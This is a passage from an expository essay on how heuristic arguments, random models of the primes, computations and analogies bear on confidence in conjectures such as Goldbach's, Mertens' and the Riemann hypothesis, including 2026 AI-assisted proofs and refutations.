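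The method also gives estimates where checking is infeasible. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. If its outputs behave like independent coin flips, there is about a 63% chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros, but nobody could try all 2<sup>256</sup> inputs to find out. Christiano and colleagues hope to apply such estimates to neural networks. They sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments and nobody has exact rules for which arguments are acceptable. They list six properties that a program for weighing heuristic arguments should have, and they know of no program that has all six.

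### A random model of the primes

In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér turned this kind of reasoning into a general model. *Small scale distribution of linear patterns of primes* (2023) describes the model as treating each number n as prime with probability 1/ln n, independently of every other number. To predict something about the primes, you work out what would almost certainly be true of a set chosen this way.

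Unlike the real primes, Cramér's random "primes" include about as many even numbers as odd ones, and many pairs of consecutive numbers. *Primes in short intervals* (2020) therefore uses a corrected model, which discards every number with a small prime factor and raises the probability for the rest to keep the overall density the same. Discarding the multiples of 2, 3 and 5 leaves 4/15 of all numbers, so near 1,000,000 the probability for each remaining number rises from 7.2% to about 27%. The corrected model gives accurate predictions for prime pairs and for larger groups of primes with fixed gaps.

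The density 1/ln n can itself be derived heuristically. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and the probability that a prime p does not divide a random number is 1 − 1/p. Christiano and colleagues treat these events as independent, multiply the probabilities, and solve the resulting equation for the density, which gives 1/ln x. But multiplying over the actual primes up to x gives only about 0.56/ln x. Stopping at √x, which is enough to establish that a number is prime, gives about 1.12/ln x. So the presumption of independence is slightly wrong once the primes are large compared with x, and the same error also appears in a failure of Cramér's model.

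### Goldbach's conjecture

The corrected model gives a formula for the number of ways to split an even number into two primes. For example, 1,000,000 can be split into two positive whole numbers a and b in 500,000 ways, ignoring order. Under Cramér's model, a and b are both prime with probability 1/(ln a × ln b). Adding these probabilities over all the splits gives an expected total of about 3,077 splits into two primes.

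Next come the corrections for small primes:

- Since a and b add up to an even number, they are either both odd or both even. Both are odd in half of the splits, where independence would suggest a quarter. This doubles the estimate to 6,154.
- 1,000,000 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so a and b both avoid being multiples of 3 only if both leave a remainder of 2. That happens in a third of the splits, where independence would suggest 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the correction is 3/4.
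- 5 divides 1,000,000, so a is a multiple of 5 exactly when b is. Both avoid it in 4/5 of the splits instead of 16/25, which gives a correction of 5/4.

The corrections for larger primes are closer to 1. The corrections for all the odd primes multiply to about 0.880, which gives a final estimate of 5,417. The actual number of splits is 5,402.

| Even number | Cramér's model | Corrected model | Actual count |
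|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>4</sup> | 77 | 135 | 127 |
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 3,077 | 5,417 | 5,402 |
| 10<sup>8</sup> | 165,629 | 291,579 | 291,400 |

Correcting for 2 and 5 but not 3 would have given a prediction of about 7,700 splits of 1,000,000, which is worse than correcting for 2 alone. Christiano and colleagues expect that, with any method, a valid argument can make an estimate less accurate by removing one of two errors that had been cancelling each other out.

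As Gowers explains, the model also predicts that even multiples of 3 have about twice as many splits as other even numbers. Even among small numbers, 96 and 102, which are multiples of 3, have 7 and 8 splits, while 98 has only 3. The number 100 has 6, partly because it is divisible by 5.

The formula can also be used to estimate the chance of an exception among the even numbers nobody has checked. According to *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026), the record for checking every even number is still 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, set by Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi. The formula gives its lowest values, about 0.66 × n/(ln n)<sup>2</sup>, for even numbers with no small odd prime factors. At 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> that is 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> splits. If the actual number varies around this average by chance, the probability of no splits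 at all is e<sup>−1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup></sup>, a decimal point followed by about 600 trillion zeros. Adding the probabilities for all larger even numbers hardly changes this, because the expected number of splits keeps rising.

By the same calculation, the expected number of exceptions above 1,000 is less than 0.0001. So someone who trusts the model should have been almost sure of the conjecture before anyone checked the next four quintillion numbers.

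Gowers gives two reasons why the counts are much stronger evidence than the mere fact that every number has a split. First, they test a more general claim, that the random model makes accurate predictions, and a more general claim can fail in more ways. Second, the predictions are far more precise, so they can fail more easily.

A rough likelihood ratio shows how much precision matters. Someone with no model might think that 10<sup>8</sup> could have anywhere from 1 to 50 million splits, with every tenfold range equally likely. For this person, the probability of a count within 0.2% of the predicted 291,579 is about 1 in 4,400, while under the model it is about 0.7. The actual count is that close, so it favors the model by about 3,000 to 1. Learning only that 10<sup>8</sup> has at least one split would give a ratio of 1, because both the model and this person already expect that.

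That ratio compares the model with ignorance. A rival view is that the formula works almost everywhere but fails at some enormous number, for a reason nobody has thought of. The ratio between the model and this view is also 1, since both predict the same table. So the 600 trillion zeros don't measure how doubtful Goldbach's conjecture is. If you think the probability that such a reason exists is one in a thousand, your credence in the conjecture should be 0.999, however unlikely it is to fail by chance. Gowers thinks the tables leave "virtually no room for doubt", which amounts to judging that no such reason exists.

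Some results limit how badly Goldbach's conjecture could fail. *Empirical verification of a new generalisation of Goldbach's conjecture* (2023) cites a theorem that the number of exceptions up to x grows no faster than x<sup>0.879</sup>, so the share of even numbers that are exceptions shrinks toward zero. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker form of the conjecture: every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd count of prime factors. In 2024 Alexander Mangerel had proved this only for sufficiently large numbers, and only by assuming a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis. Goldbach's conjecture implies the new theorem, so by Pólya's rule the proof makes the conjecture more credible. The increase should be tiny, because the weaker statement was almost certain whether or not Goldbach's conjecture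 is true, given that about half of all numbers have an odd count of prime factors.

### The Mertens conjecture

For Goldbach's conjecture, the heuristic and the checked cases agree. For the Mertens conjecture they pointed in opposite directions for decades.

The Mertens conjecture is that M(x), the total score of the whole numbers up to x, always lies between −√x and √x for x > 1. A number scores 0 if the square of a prime divides it. Otherwise it scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Thus 6 scores +1, 7 scores −1 and 12 scores 0, and M(10) is −1. M(x) resembles the L(n) of Pólya's conjecture, except that L(n) also includes numbers with repeated factors.

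Thomas Stieltjes suggested this in a letter in 1885. Franz Mertens published it in 1897 with a 50-page table of values up to 10,000, and called it "very probable". R. D. von Sterneck extended the tables to 5,000,000 and proposed a stricter limit of ½√x for x above 200, which he called an "extremely probable number-theoretic law".

Von Sterneck's limit fails first at 7,725,030,629, where M(x) is 43,947 and the limit is 43,946. No check has found a value of x that breaks the original limit. *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture* (Hurst, 2016) calculated M(x) for every x up to 10<sup>16</sup>. Beyond the first few hundred numbers, the ratio M(x)/√x stayed between −0.525 and 0.571. The ratio is also unremarkable at isolated, much larger values of x. *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function* (Hurst, 2026) reports a 34.6-day computation of M(10<sup>25</sup>),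 where the ratio is only −0.08.

#### Why mathematicians expected it to fail

The simplest heuristic treats the scores as coin flips. About 61% of numbers have a non-zero score, so M(x) would behave like a random walk of 0.61x steps, with a typical distance from zero of √(0.61x), or 0.78√x. At any given point, such a walk has about a 20% chance of being outside the Mertens limits. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about random walks, implies that its largest excursions grow like √(x ln ln x), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √x. *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) attributes the failure of the conjecture to this law.

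The coin-flip model correctly predicts that the Mertens conjecture is false, but it greatly overestimates the size of M(x). A coin-flip walk would have less than a one in a million chance of staying inside the limits from 200 to 10<sup>16</sup>, so Hurst's calculations are strong evidence against treating the scores as independent. In *Disproof of the Mertens Conjecture*, Odlyzko and te Riele estimated that M(x)/√x is typically about 0.17, less than a quarter of what coin flips would give, and called growth rates based on coin flips "quite questionable".

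The better heuristic uses the waves in ln x that also explain the late exceptions to Pólya's conjecture. If the Mertens conjecture were true, M(x)/√x would be a sum of such waves whose heights add up to infinity, so it would exceed any limit unless the frequencies γ satisfied infinitely many exact equations. Ingham's 1942 warning about such equations therefore applied here too. According to Odlyzko and te Riele, most experts concluded that the conjecture was unlikely to be true, though no one had yet found a violation, even of von Sterneck's stricter limit.

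#### The disproof and the first counterexample

Odlyzko and te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 by finding a place where the waves do line up. They ranked the waves from the first 400 γ by height and found that the heights of the tallest 70 add up to 1.0787, just enough to exceed the limit if those waves all peak at nearly the same point. To estimate how far they might have to look, they presumed that the waves were independent. If each wave has a 1 in 10 chance of being close enough to its peak, then all 70 should be close enough about once in 10<sup>70</sup> tries.

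There were too many values of ln x to search one by one, so Odlyzko and te Riele restated the task as a search for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and used a then-new algorithm by Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász. Calculating 2,000 values of γ to more than 100 decimal digits took 40 hours on one machine, and the search then took about 10 hours on a Cray-1 supercomputer. This proved that M(x)/√x exceeds 1.06 infinitely often and falls below −1.009 infinitely often. Hurst later improved these figures to 1.826 and −1.838.

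The proof doesn't give a specific x that breaks the limit, and nobody knows one yet. But mathematicians have lowered the upper bound on the first counterexample, as Kim and Nguyen (2025) recount in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*.

| Source of the bound | First counterexample is below e to the power of |
|---|---|
| Odlyzko and te Riele's data, with a theorem by Pintz (1987) | 3.21 × 10<sup>64</sup> |
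| Kotnik and te Riele (2006) | 1.59 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Saouter and te Riele (2014) | 1.004 × 10<sup>33</sup> |
| Kim and Rozmarynowycz (2023) | 1.017 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Kim and Nguyen (2025) | 1.96 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The first counterexample thus lies between 10<sup>16</sup>, which has 17 digits, and a number with about 8.5 quintillion digits. *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) says that trying to locate it precisely is futile for now.

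The latest bound also counts against a different kind of heuristic. In 2004 Kotnik and van de Lune fitted a curve to the computed peaks of M(x)/√x and extrapolated it to predict a first counterexample near e to the power of 5.15 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Kim and Nguyen proved that one occurs at an exponent about 26,000 times smaller. People who relied on the known values of M(x) were wrong first about whether the conjecture was true and then about how soon it would fail.

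Stieltjes also claimed to have proved that M(x)/√x stays within *some* fixed limits. No proof was found in his papers, and *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) reports that most experts think this claim is also false. The 1985 disproof doesn't settle it, and the main reason for doubt is still the argument about waves.

### Where heuristics fail

Cramér's model predicts that primes are spread evenly across windows of length (ln x)<sup>A</sup>, for any A greater than 2. As x grows, the percentage difference between the number of primes in the window starting at x and (ln x)<sup>A−1</sup> should shrink to zero. Near 10<sup>100</sup>, with A = 3, the model predicts about 53,000 primes in every window of about 12 million numbers. In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the prediction is false for every such A. However large x gets, some windows contain more primes than predicted by a fixed percentage,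 and others contain fewer.

Small primes are again the cause. Let P be the product of all primes up to some limit. Whether a small prime divides P × m + k depends only on k, so all windows that start at a multiple of P lose the same positions to the small primes. The number of positions left differs slightly from what independence predicts, and when it is higher, some of these windows contain too many primes. *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (2019) traces the failure to Cramér's random primes being spread evenly over all remainders, including those that real primes avoid. Andrew Granville's corrected model accounts for this.

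*Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) notes that Maier's deviations are extremely small, but adds that they should perhaps shake one's confidence in the model. They matter little for Goldbach's conjecture, because counting the ways to write n as a sum of two primes covers the whole range up to n, and Maier's intervals are tiny by comparison. *A heuristic study of the distribution of primes* (2018) describes a conjecture that, over longer intervals, Cramér's model overestimates how much the number of primes varies from one interval to another. If the conjecture is right, the model gives twice the correct variance for intervals of length √N near N. Anyone relying on the model therefore needs to know the scale at which they are using it.

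Sometimes two plausible ideas conflict, as do two that G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood proposed in 1923. The first was that every pattern of primes occurs infinitely often unless divisibility rules it out, at a rate given by the same corrections as in the Goldbach calculation. The pattern x, x + 2, x + 4, for example, can't be all prime beyond 3, 5, 7, because one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3. The second was that no stretch of y consecutive numbers further along contains more primes than the first y numbers do. There are 25 primes up to 100, so no later run of 100 numbers should have more than 25. This second idea fits the tables, and it seems natural because primes become rarer.

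In the early 1970s Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the two conjectures can't both be true. They marked the primes and their negatives between −y/2 and y/2. Primes are most common near zero, so this gives two dense stretches instead of the single, thinning stretch from 1 to y. For y = 100, there are 30 marks, compared with 25 primes up to 100. For large enough y, there are still more marks than primes up to y even after dropping the smallest primes to remove the obstacles. If the first conjecture is true, this pattern of marks occurs infinitely often among the primes, and each occurrence is a counterexample to the second. Thomas Engelsma later found an explicit pattern of 447 positions within 3,159 consecutive numbers, but there are only 446 primes up to 3,159.

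Nobody has proved which conjecture is false, but most number theorists suspect the second. A model supports the first, and the frequencies it predicts match the counts. The second is based on small cases and a general impression about primes, and its first counterexample is probably far beyond any table.

A heuristic can also fail because an equation has structure that the argument leaves out. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions an argument by Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that a<sup>k</sup> + b<sup>k</sup> = c<sup>k</sup> has no solutions in positive whole numbers when k is above 2. In a simple version of the argument, there are roughly N<sup>3</sup> choices of a, b and c with c between N and 2N, and the difference between the two sides is spread over roughly N<sup>k</sup> values, so the expected number of solutions in this range is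 about N<sup>3−k</sup>. For k = 4 that is 1/N, so we should expect no solutions beyond the first few numbers. For k = 3 it is a constant for every doubling of N, which implies infinitely many solutions. But mathematicians have known since the eighteenth century that there are none for cubes.

Gowers's nearly whole number, e<sup>π√163</sup>, is a case where a different assumption fails, that the digits of a number with no special connection to whole numbers behave as if random. Its decimal part is 0.99999999999925…, and random digits would begin with twelve 9s only once in a trillion times. Someone who saw those 9s could reasonably conclude that the number is whole. The likelihood ratio favors that hypothesis over randomness by a trillion to one, even though both hypotheses are false.

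The small terms that keep e<sup>π√163</sup> from being whole come from a series in the theory of modular functions. The largest is about −196,884/e<sup>π√163</sup>, or −0.00000000000075, which matches the gap. The same series predicts that e<sup>π√67</sup> falls short of 5,280<sup>3</sup> + 744 by about 0.0000013, and it does. So there was a reason for the twelve 9s, as the no-coincidence principle would suggest, but it makes the number only nearly whole. Strong evidence against one explanation of a pattern supports the others that predicted the same pattern, including any that nobody has considered yet.

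### What makes a heuristic strong

The Goldbach formula and Kotnik and van de Lune's curve both matched the data that existed when they were proposed. The curve was fitted to those data, but the Goldbach formula has no adjustable constant, since its 0.66 comes from multiplying the corrections for each prime. Hardy and Littlewood published the formula in 1923, well before computers could count the splits of 10<sup>8</sup>, so the later counts could have refuted it. Von Sterneck's ½√x had much less support, because he chose the ½ after looking at the table.

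It also helps to know when a heuristic fails. Cramér's model fails for neighbouring numbers and for windows of length (ln x)<sup>A</sup>, and mathematicians understand both failures well enough to say which other predictions they affect. No one has a similar understanding of when the assumption that digits behave randomly fails, because a series like the one for e<sup>π√163</sup> could be present without anyone noticing. An argument with no known exceptions may look more reliable than one with several only because nobody has studied its failures.

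Support from a separate line of reasoning can make up for a weak derivation. Gowers describes self-avoiding walks, paths on a square grid that never visit the same point twice. Physicists predicted that the average distance between the ends of an n-step walk grows like n<sup>3/4</sup>, using operations that mathematicians consider invalid, such as letting the number of dimensions tend to zero. Experiments confirmed the prediction. Mathematicians later derived the same exponent rigorously from a different assumption, that the walks have a certain symmetry at large scales, which further raised their already high confidence in the prediction.

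Such agreement is weaker evidence when the arguments share assumptions. Suppose two arguments each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If the risks are independent, the chance that both mislead is 1%. If half of each risk comes from a common assumption, that chance is a little over 5%, so the second argument only about halves the risk. The Goldbach formula also has two derivations. Hardy and Littlewood obtained it by adding up waves with simple frequencies and assuming that the rest of the sum was too small to matter, and the random model gives the same formula. But both derivations assume that nothing beyond the small primes links a and n − a, so their agreement does little to rule out an undiscovered connection.

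## Settled conjectures: how well belief has fared

Goldbach's conjecture is still open, so nobody can say yet whether mathematicians are right to be so sure of it. Settled conjectures, whether proved or refuted, are a better test of such confidence. If experts had been right about nearly all of them, a strong consensus would be good evidence for an open conjecture.

### Looking for a fair count

Lists of refuted beliefs are easy to find and useful for learning how conjectures go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often conjectures fail, because they include only failures. *Refutations of Conventional Wisdom* has seven entries, including Pólya's conjecture, the belief that li(x) always exceeds the number of primes up to x, and Fermat's claim that 2<sup>2<sup>m</sup></sup> + 1 is always prime. Fermat's claim holds for m from 0 to 4, but Euler found that the next number, 4,294,967,297,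 is 641 × 6,700,417.

Estimating how often believed conjectures turn out to be true requires a set of conjectures chosen before anyone knew the answers. Thomas Bloom's online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős comes closer, since a problem belongs in it whichever way the answer goes. But Erdős often asked a question without saying which answer he expected, so a disproof doesn't always show that a belief was wrong. Polls do record beliefs, but often about open questions. William Gasarch, a computer scientist, has polled colleagues on P versus NP three times, and the share who expected P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. These figures measure how confident the field is, but no one can check whether that confidence is justified until someone settles the question.

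The closest thing to a count of how often conjectures fail comes from 372 groups of results that OpenAI published on October 6, 2026. An unreleased model produced them after working on about 4,000 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report 78 counterexamples, or 21%, in *On mass-produced math*. A rougher search of the abstracts, in 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), found about 50 groups that mention a disproof or counterexample, or 13%. Neither figure is exactly the rate at which beliefs fail, because some of the results classed as general proofs in the first count also disprove something, and nobody had a firm view on some of the problems.

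The model also solved fewer than one problem in ten, and false statements may be easier or harder for it to settle than true ones. Suppose 10% of the 4,000 statements are false, and the model can settle 20% of the false ones and 8% of the true ones. It would then produce 80 refutations and 288 proofs, which is close to what OpenAI published. It would produce the same counts if 40% were false and it could settle 5% of the false ones and 12% of the true ones. So we can't tell from this batch whether one in ten of the statements is false or four in ten. The batch does suggest that, for a well-known open statement about which you know nothing else, a credence of 0.8 is easier to defend than 0.99.

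Outcomes also vary by field. 机器之心 found more proofs than refutations in most areas, but more refutations in algebra and operator algebras. Two of the refuted conjectures were Irving Kaplansky's, about algebraic systems built from groups. Giles Gardam had already refuted a third conjecture in that family in 2021, which was a reason to trust the other two less.

Proved special cases had a mixed record as evidence for the full conjecture. Hadwiger's conjecture of 1943 generalizes the four color theorem, and mathematicians had proved it for small cases, but the model constructed arbitrarily large counterexamples. Mahler's conjecture of 1939 concerns the volumes of convex shapes. Mathematicians had settled the symmetric three-dimensional case shortly before 2026, and the model proved the conjecture in every dimension.

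A tally of refutations would miss the cases where a proof went against expert opinion. *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes one such case and two of other kinds. According to Aaronson, nobody seriously doubted that L = BPL, which means roughly that random choices don't help programs with very little memory, and the model proved it. Many specialists did doubt the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even a slightly better approximation than the known one is out of reach, and the model proved that too. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007 whether a quantum computer can carry out any operation on its qubits efficiently if it may consult a suitable classical lookup table. Most experts expected the answer to be no, but it is yes. Three examples from one blog post can't establish how often expert opinion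 is right, but they show that "what experts believe" can mean anything from near unanimity to a slight leaning.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Experts have weighed the evidence for the Riemann hypothesis in print without knowing the answer, so it allows a closer look. The hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from trivial ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2 and so lie on a single vertical line. These nontrivial zeros supply the frequencies γ of the waves in the prime count. If the hypothesis is true, li(x) never differs from the true count by much more than √x.

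Gowers collected the arguments in 2023:

- Computers had found no exception up to a height of about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup>, a range that contains some 12 trillion zeros.
- Mathematicians had proved that at least 40% of all the zeros are on the line, and that zeros far from it are rare.
- The zeros are spaced like the eigenvalues of large random matrices. This connection led to predictions that nobody would otherwise have guessed, and computations agreed with them.
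- Mathematicians had proved a good number of the hypothesis's consequences by other methods, and had refuted none.
- Close analogues of the hypothesis, for other zeta functions, were already theorems.

Andrew Odlyzko, who helped disprove the Mertens conjecture, knew the computations as well as anyone and remained agnostic about the Riemann hypothesis. There are reasons to expect any exception to be near an unusually high peak of the zeta function, so he examined 175 million consecutive zeros at heights around 10<sup>20</sup>, where exceptions seemed more likely, and found none. This was a more severe test than checking zeros from the bottom up, but he warned that the function "reaches its asymptotic behavior slowly", so that even behavior near the 10<sup>20</sup>th zero does not represent what happens much higher.

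The slowness arises because the typical size of the function's fluctuations at height t depends on ln ln t, which is 3.4 at 3 × 10<sup>12</sup>, 3.8 near the 10<sup>20</sup>th zero and 7.7 at 10<sup>1000</sup>. Under the earlier invented rule, where a false claim has a 1/d chance of having no exception up to 10<sup>d</sup>, the 12 trillion zeros favor the hypothesis by only about 12 to 1.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the proof was verified by the communities that maintain Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and its library Mathlib. The believers were right, but this one result is weak evidence that they were better judges than Odlyzko, because someone with a credence of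 0.9 gave the actual outcome only 1.8 times the probability that someone at 0.5 did. The proof also doesn't affect Odlyzko's warning, which was about how much the computed zeros could show.

We can't rank the arguments by the outcome either, since they all pointed the same way. We can compare them by asking how each would have looked if the hypothesis had failed for only a few zeros, at enormous heights. The first three would have looked the same. The 12 trillion zeros would still have been on the line, the 40% theorem would still have been true, and a few stray zeros would not have altered the spacing statistics. This evidence was strong against cruder alternatives, such as zeros scattered on both sides of the line, but its likelihood ratio against rare and distant exceptions was close to 1.

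Gowers's paper includes an appealing argument, from Aled Walker, that the zeta function is unlikely to have almost all but not all of its zeros on the line, though some similar functions do. The zeta function arises naturally, so its zeros should form a natural set. Such a set might lie entirely on the line or scatter around it, but it is hard to imagine one that lies almost entirely on it. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described functions that share much of the zeta function's symmetry but have infinitely many zeros off the line. Enrico Bombieri and Dennis Hejhal later showed, under certain assumptions, that almost all the zeros of functions like these are on it. Unlike the zeta function, these functions can't be written as a product over the primes.

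机器之心 reports that, in the October batch, OpenAI's model proved a partial result: no zero of the zeta function has a real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so by Pólya's rule the proof should raise confidence in the hypothesis. If the result had a one in two chance of being true even with the hypothesis false, the likelihood ratio was 2, and a credence of 0.9 should have risen to about 0.95. That is a larger increase than checking several trillion more zeros would have justified, because the theorem covers zeros at every height.

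### Analogy as evidence

André Weil and Pierre Deligne proved versions of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements, and their proofs cover every case. In *Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy*, Nappo, Cangiotti and Sisti (2022) quote the mathematician Harold Edwards, who says these theorems "provide some of the best reasons" for believing the original hypothesis. They also cite another expert who considered the theorems stronger evidence than the zeros checked so far.

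Pólya thought a theorem about one kind of object could be evidence about another if the two were analogous, and that the analogy was as strong as the hope that they have a "common ground", some deeper fact that explains both. Nappo and colleagues turn this into a Bayesian argument in which the theorem makes a common ground more probable, and a common ground makes the conjecture more probable.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 0.3 chance that a conjecture and an analogous theorem share a common ground. The conjecture has probability 0.95 if they do and 0.6 if they don't, or 0.71 overall. If the theorem had a 0.9 chance of being true with a common ground and 0.5 without one, proving it raises the probability of a common ground to 0.44 and that of the conjecture to 0.75. If the theorem had only a 0.1 chance without a common ground, proving it raises those probabilities to 0.79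 and 0.88. So an analogy adds little support when the theorem would have been unsurprising without a common ground, and it can never raise the conjecture's probability above 0.95, its value if the common ground were certain.

Nappo and colleagues show how much analogies vary by comparing two arguments that a convex polyhedron with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. (For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.) The first argument starts from flat polygons, where V − E + F = 1. The signs alternate as the dimension goes up, which suggests that V − E + F − S = 1 for solids, where S, the number of solids, is 1. This gives the right formula, but only by matching the pattern of the symbols. The second argument is to remove one face of a cube, flatten the rest, cut it into triangles, and take the triangles away one at a time. V − E + F stays at 1 throughout, and the same steps seem possible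 for any convex polyhedron. Several nineteenth-century mathematicians thought the second argument practically settled the matter.

An analogy is better evidence for a conjecture when the reason behind the known case carries over. The Davenport–Heilbronn functions are analogues of the zeta function, but the Riemann hypothesis is false for them. The finite-field versions of the zeta function were better evidence because they share its product over primes, though mathematicians needed a good deal of theory to learn that this was the similarity to look for.

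Analogues can also help people find a proof, which Gowers gave as a reason to value them. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge's search began in a simpler mathematical setting, then moved to one where two ideas might work together.

### False as stated, nearly right in use

Some of the beliefs that failed in 2026 failed by very little. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n<sup>2</sup> steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method takes n<sup>c</sup> steps for any c below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis was that no method finds the shortest routes between every two points of an n-point network in n<sup>c</sup> steps for any c below 3. Computer scientists used both hypotheses to argue that many other problems have no algorithms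 substantially faster than the known ones. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both, with methods whose exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995.

For a list of a billion numbers, n<sup>1.9992</sup> is less than 2% smaller than n<sup>2</sup>. If the two methods were otherwise equally fast, the new one would take half as long only once the list reached about 10<sup>376</sup> numbers. A programmer who stopped looking for a much faster method because of the hypothesis has lost nothing so far. A theorist who used it to prove that some other problem needs exactly n<sup>2</sup> steps no longer has a valid proof, though a weaker assumption, such as an exponent of at least 1.99, would preserve most of the conclusion.

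The October batch contains an even narrower miss. Since the 1960s, n log n steps had been a barrier for multiplying n-digit numbers and for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. Aaronson gives the new running time as n times (log n)^0.9999999999999, where the number of 9s is approximate. For any input that a computer could hold, this saves less than one part in a billion. He certainly doesn't expect anyone to deploy the Fourier transform algorithm soon.

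Such near misses can later turn out to be larger. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that two n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in on the order of n<sup>2.81</sup> steps rather than n<sup>3</sup>, and later researchers have brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Once an exact barrier has been broken, there is usually less reason to expect the next value to hold.

Weakening a refuted conjecture doesn't always save it, either. In 1957, Warren Hirsch proposed an exact limit on how many edges you must follow to get from one corner of a many-sided shape to another. Francisco Santos refuted it in 2010, and mathematicians fell back on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows much longer paths. An OpenAI model refuted that too, as Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* These paths matter because the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear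 optimization problems, follows them. The refutation means that no version of the simplex method is fast in every case. But on the same day, OpenAI released a different algorithm that solves the larger problem of speed, so the hope behind the conjecture was sound. Similarly, the Mertens conjecture would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, which turned out to be true even though the Mertens conjecture was false.

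### What failed attempts are worth

The hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths rested mainly on the failure of many good researchers to find faster algorithms. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed. They might have had a 90% chance of discovering an algorithm with exponent 1.5 by now, but only a 10% chance of finding a faster algorithm if the best possible exponent were 1.9992. Decades of failure then favor the hypothesis over the first alternative by 10 to 1, but over the second by only about 1.1 to 1.

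| | Credence before the failures | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement exists | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Only a tiny improvement exists | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| A large improvement exists | 0.20 | 0.025 |

On these invented figures, someone could be 97.5% sure that there is no large improvement but only 75% sure of the hypothesis as stated. The failures are good evidence that there is no large improvement, which is the version most users need, but they do little to support the exact hypothesis.

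Failed attempts to refute a conjecture have the same weakness. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number of pairs exactly one unit apart, among n points in the plane, grows barely faster than n. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had tried and failed to disprove this before an AI did so in May 2026. If an expert's attempt has a 5% chance of success when the conjecture is false, one failure gives a likelihood ratio of 1.05 in the conjecture's favor. Twenty independent failures would give 2.8, but experts with the same training tend to try the same things, so the real figure is lower. Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench* recounts that in July 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. At around the same time, another model proved the cycle double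 cover conjecture, open since the 1970s. Both conjectures had withstood decades of effort, so their age did not indicate which was true.

A model that makes testable predictions supports a conjecture in a different way from a record of failed attempts. The 3SUM hypothesis, on its own, predicted only that people would keep failing to find a faster algorithm. The random model of the primes predicts the number of ways to write 10<sup>8</sup> as a sum of two primes to within 0.1%, and that prediction could easily have been wrong.

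P ≠ NP is somewhere in between. Gowers quotes an argument for it by Aaronson that rests on more than the failure to find fast algorithms. Researchers have shown that thousands of problems are NP-complete and that thousands of others have fast algorithms, and a single problem in both groups would prove P = NP. No one has found one, as if an "invisible fence" kept the groups apart. In some cases the boundary is known exactly. For example, a fast algorithm can satisfy about 7/8 of the conditions in a standard logic problem called 3-SAT, and Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-complete, even when all the conditions can be met. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture extends this pattern to many approximation problems by showing that it is hard to do any better than the known algorithms.

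This argument should also be discounted, because the thousands of chances for a collision are not independent. Every NP-complete problem can be translated into every other. The 3SUM hypothesis had similar support on a smaller scale. Researchers had linked many other problems to it, and a sufficiently fast algorithm for any of them would have refuted it, but for years none appeared. A stronger reason for confidence in P ≠ NP is the size of the improvement needed to refute it. An improvement of 0.0008 in an exponent was enough to refute the 3SUM hypothesis, while refuting P ≠ NP would take a leap from exponential to polynomial time. Mathematicians are less confident that factoring is hard, partly because it is almost certainly not NP-complete, so the collision argument doesn't cover it. If factoring were NP-complete, NP would equal coNP, because factoring questions have short, checkable proofs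 for both "yes" and "no" answers.

### Conjectures that support one another

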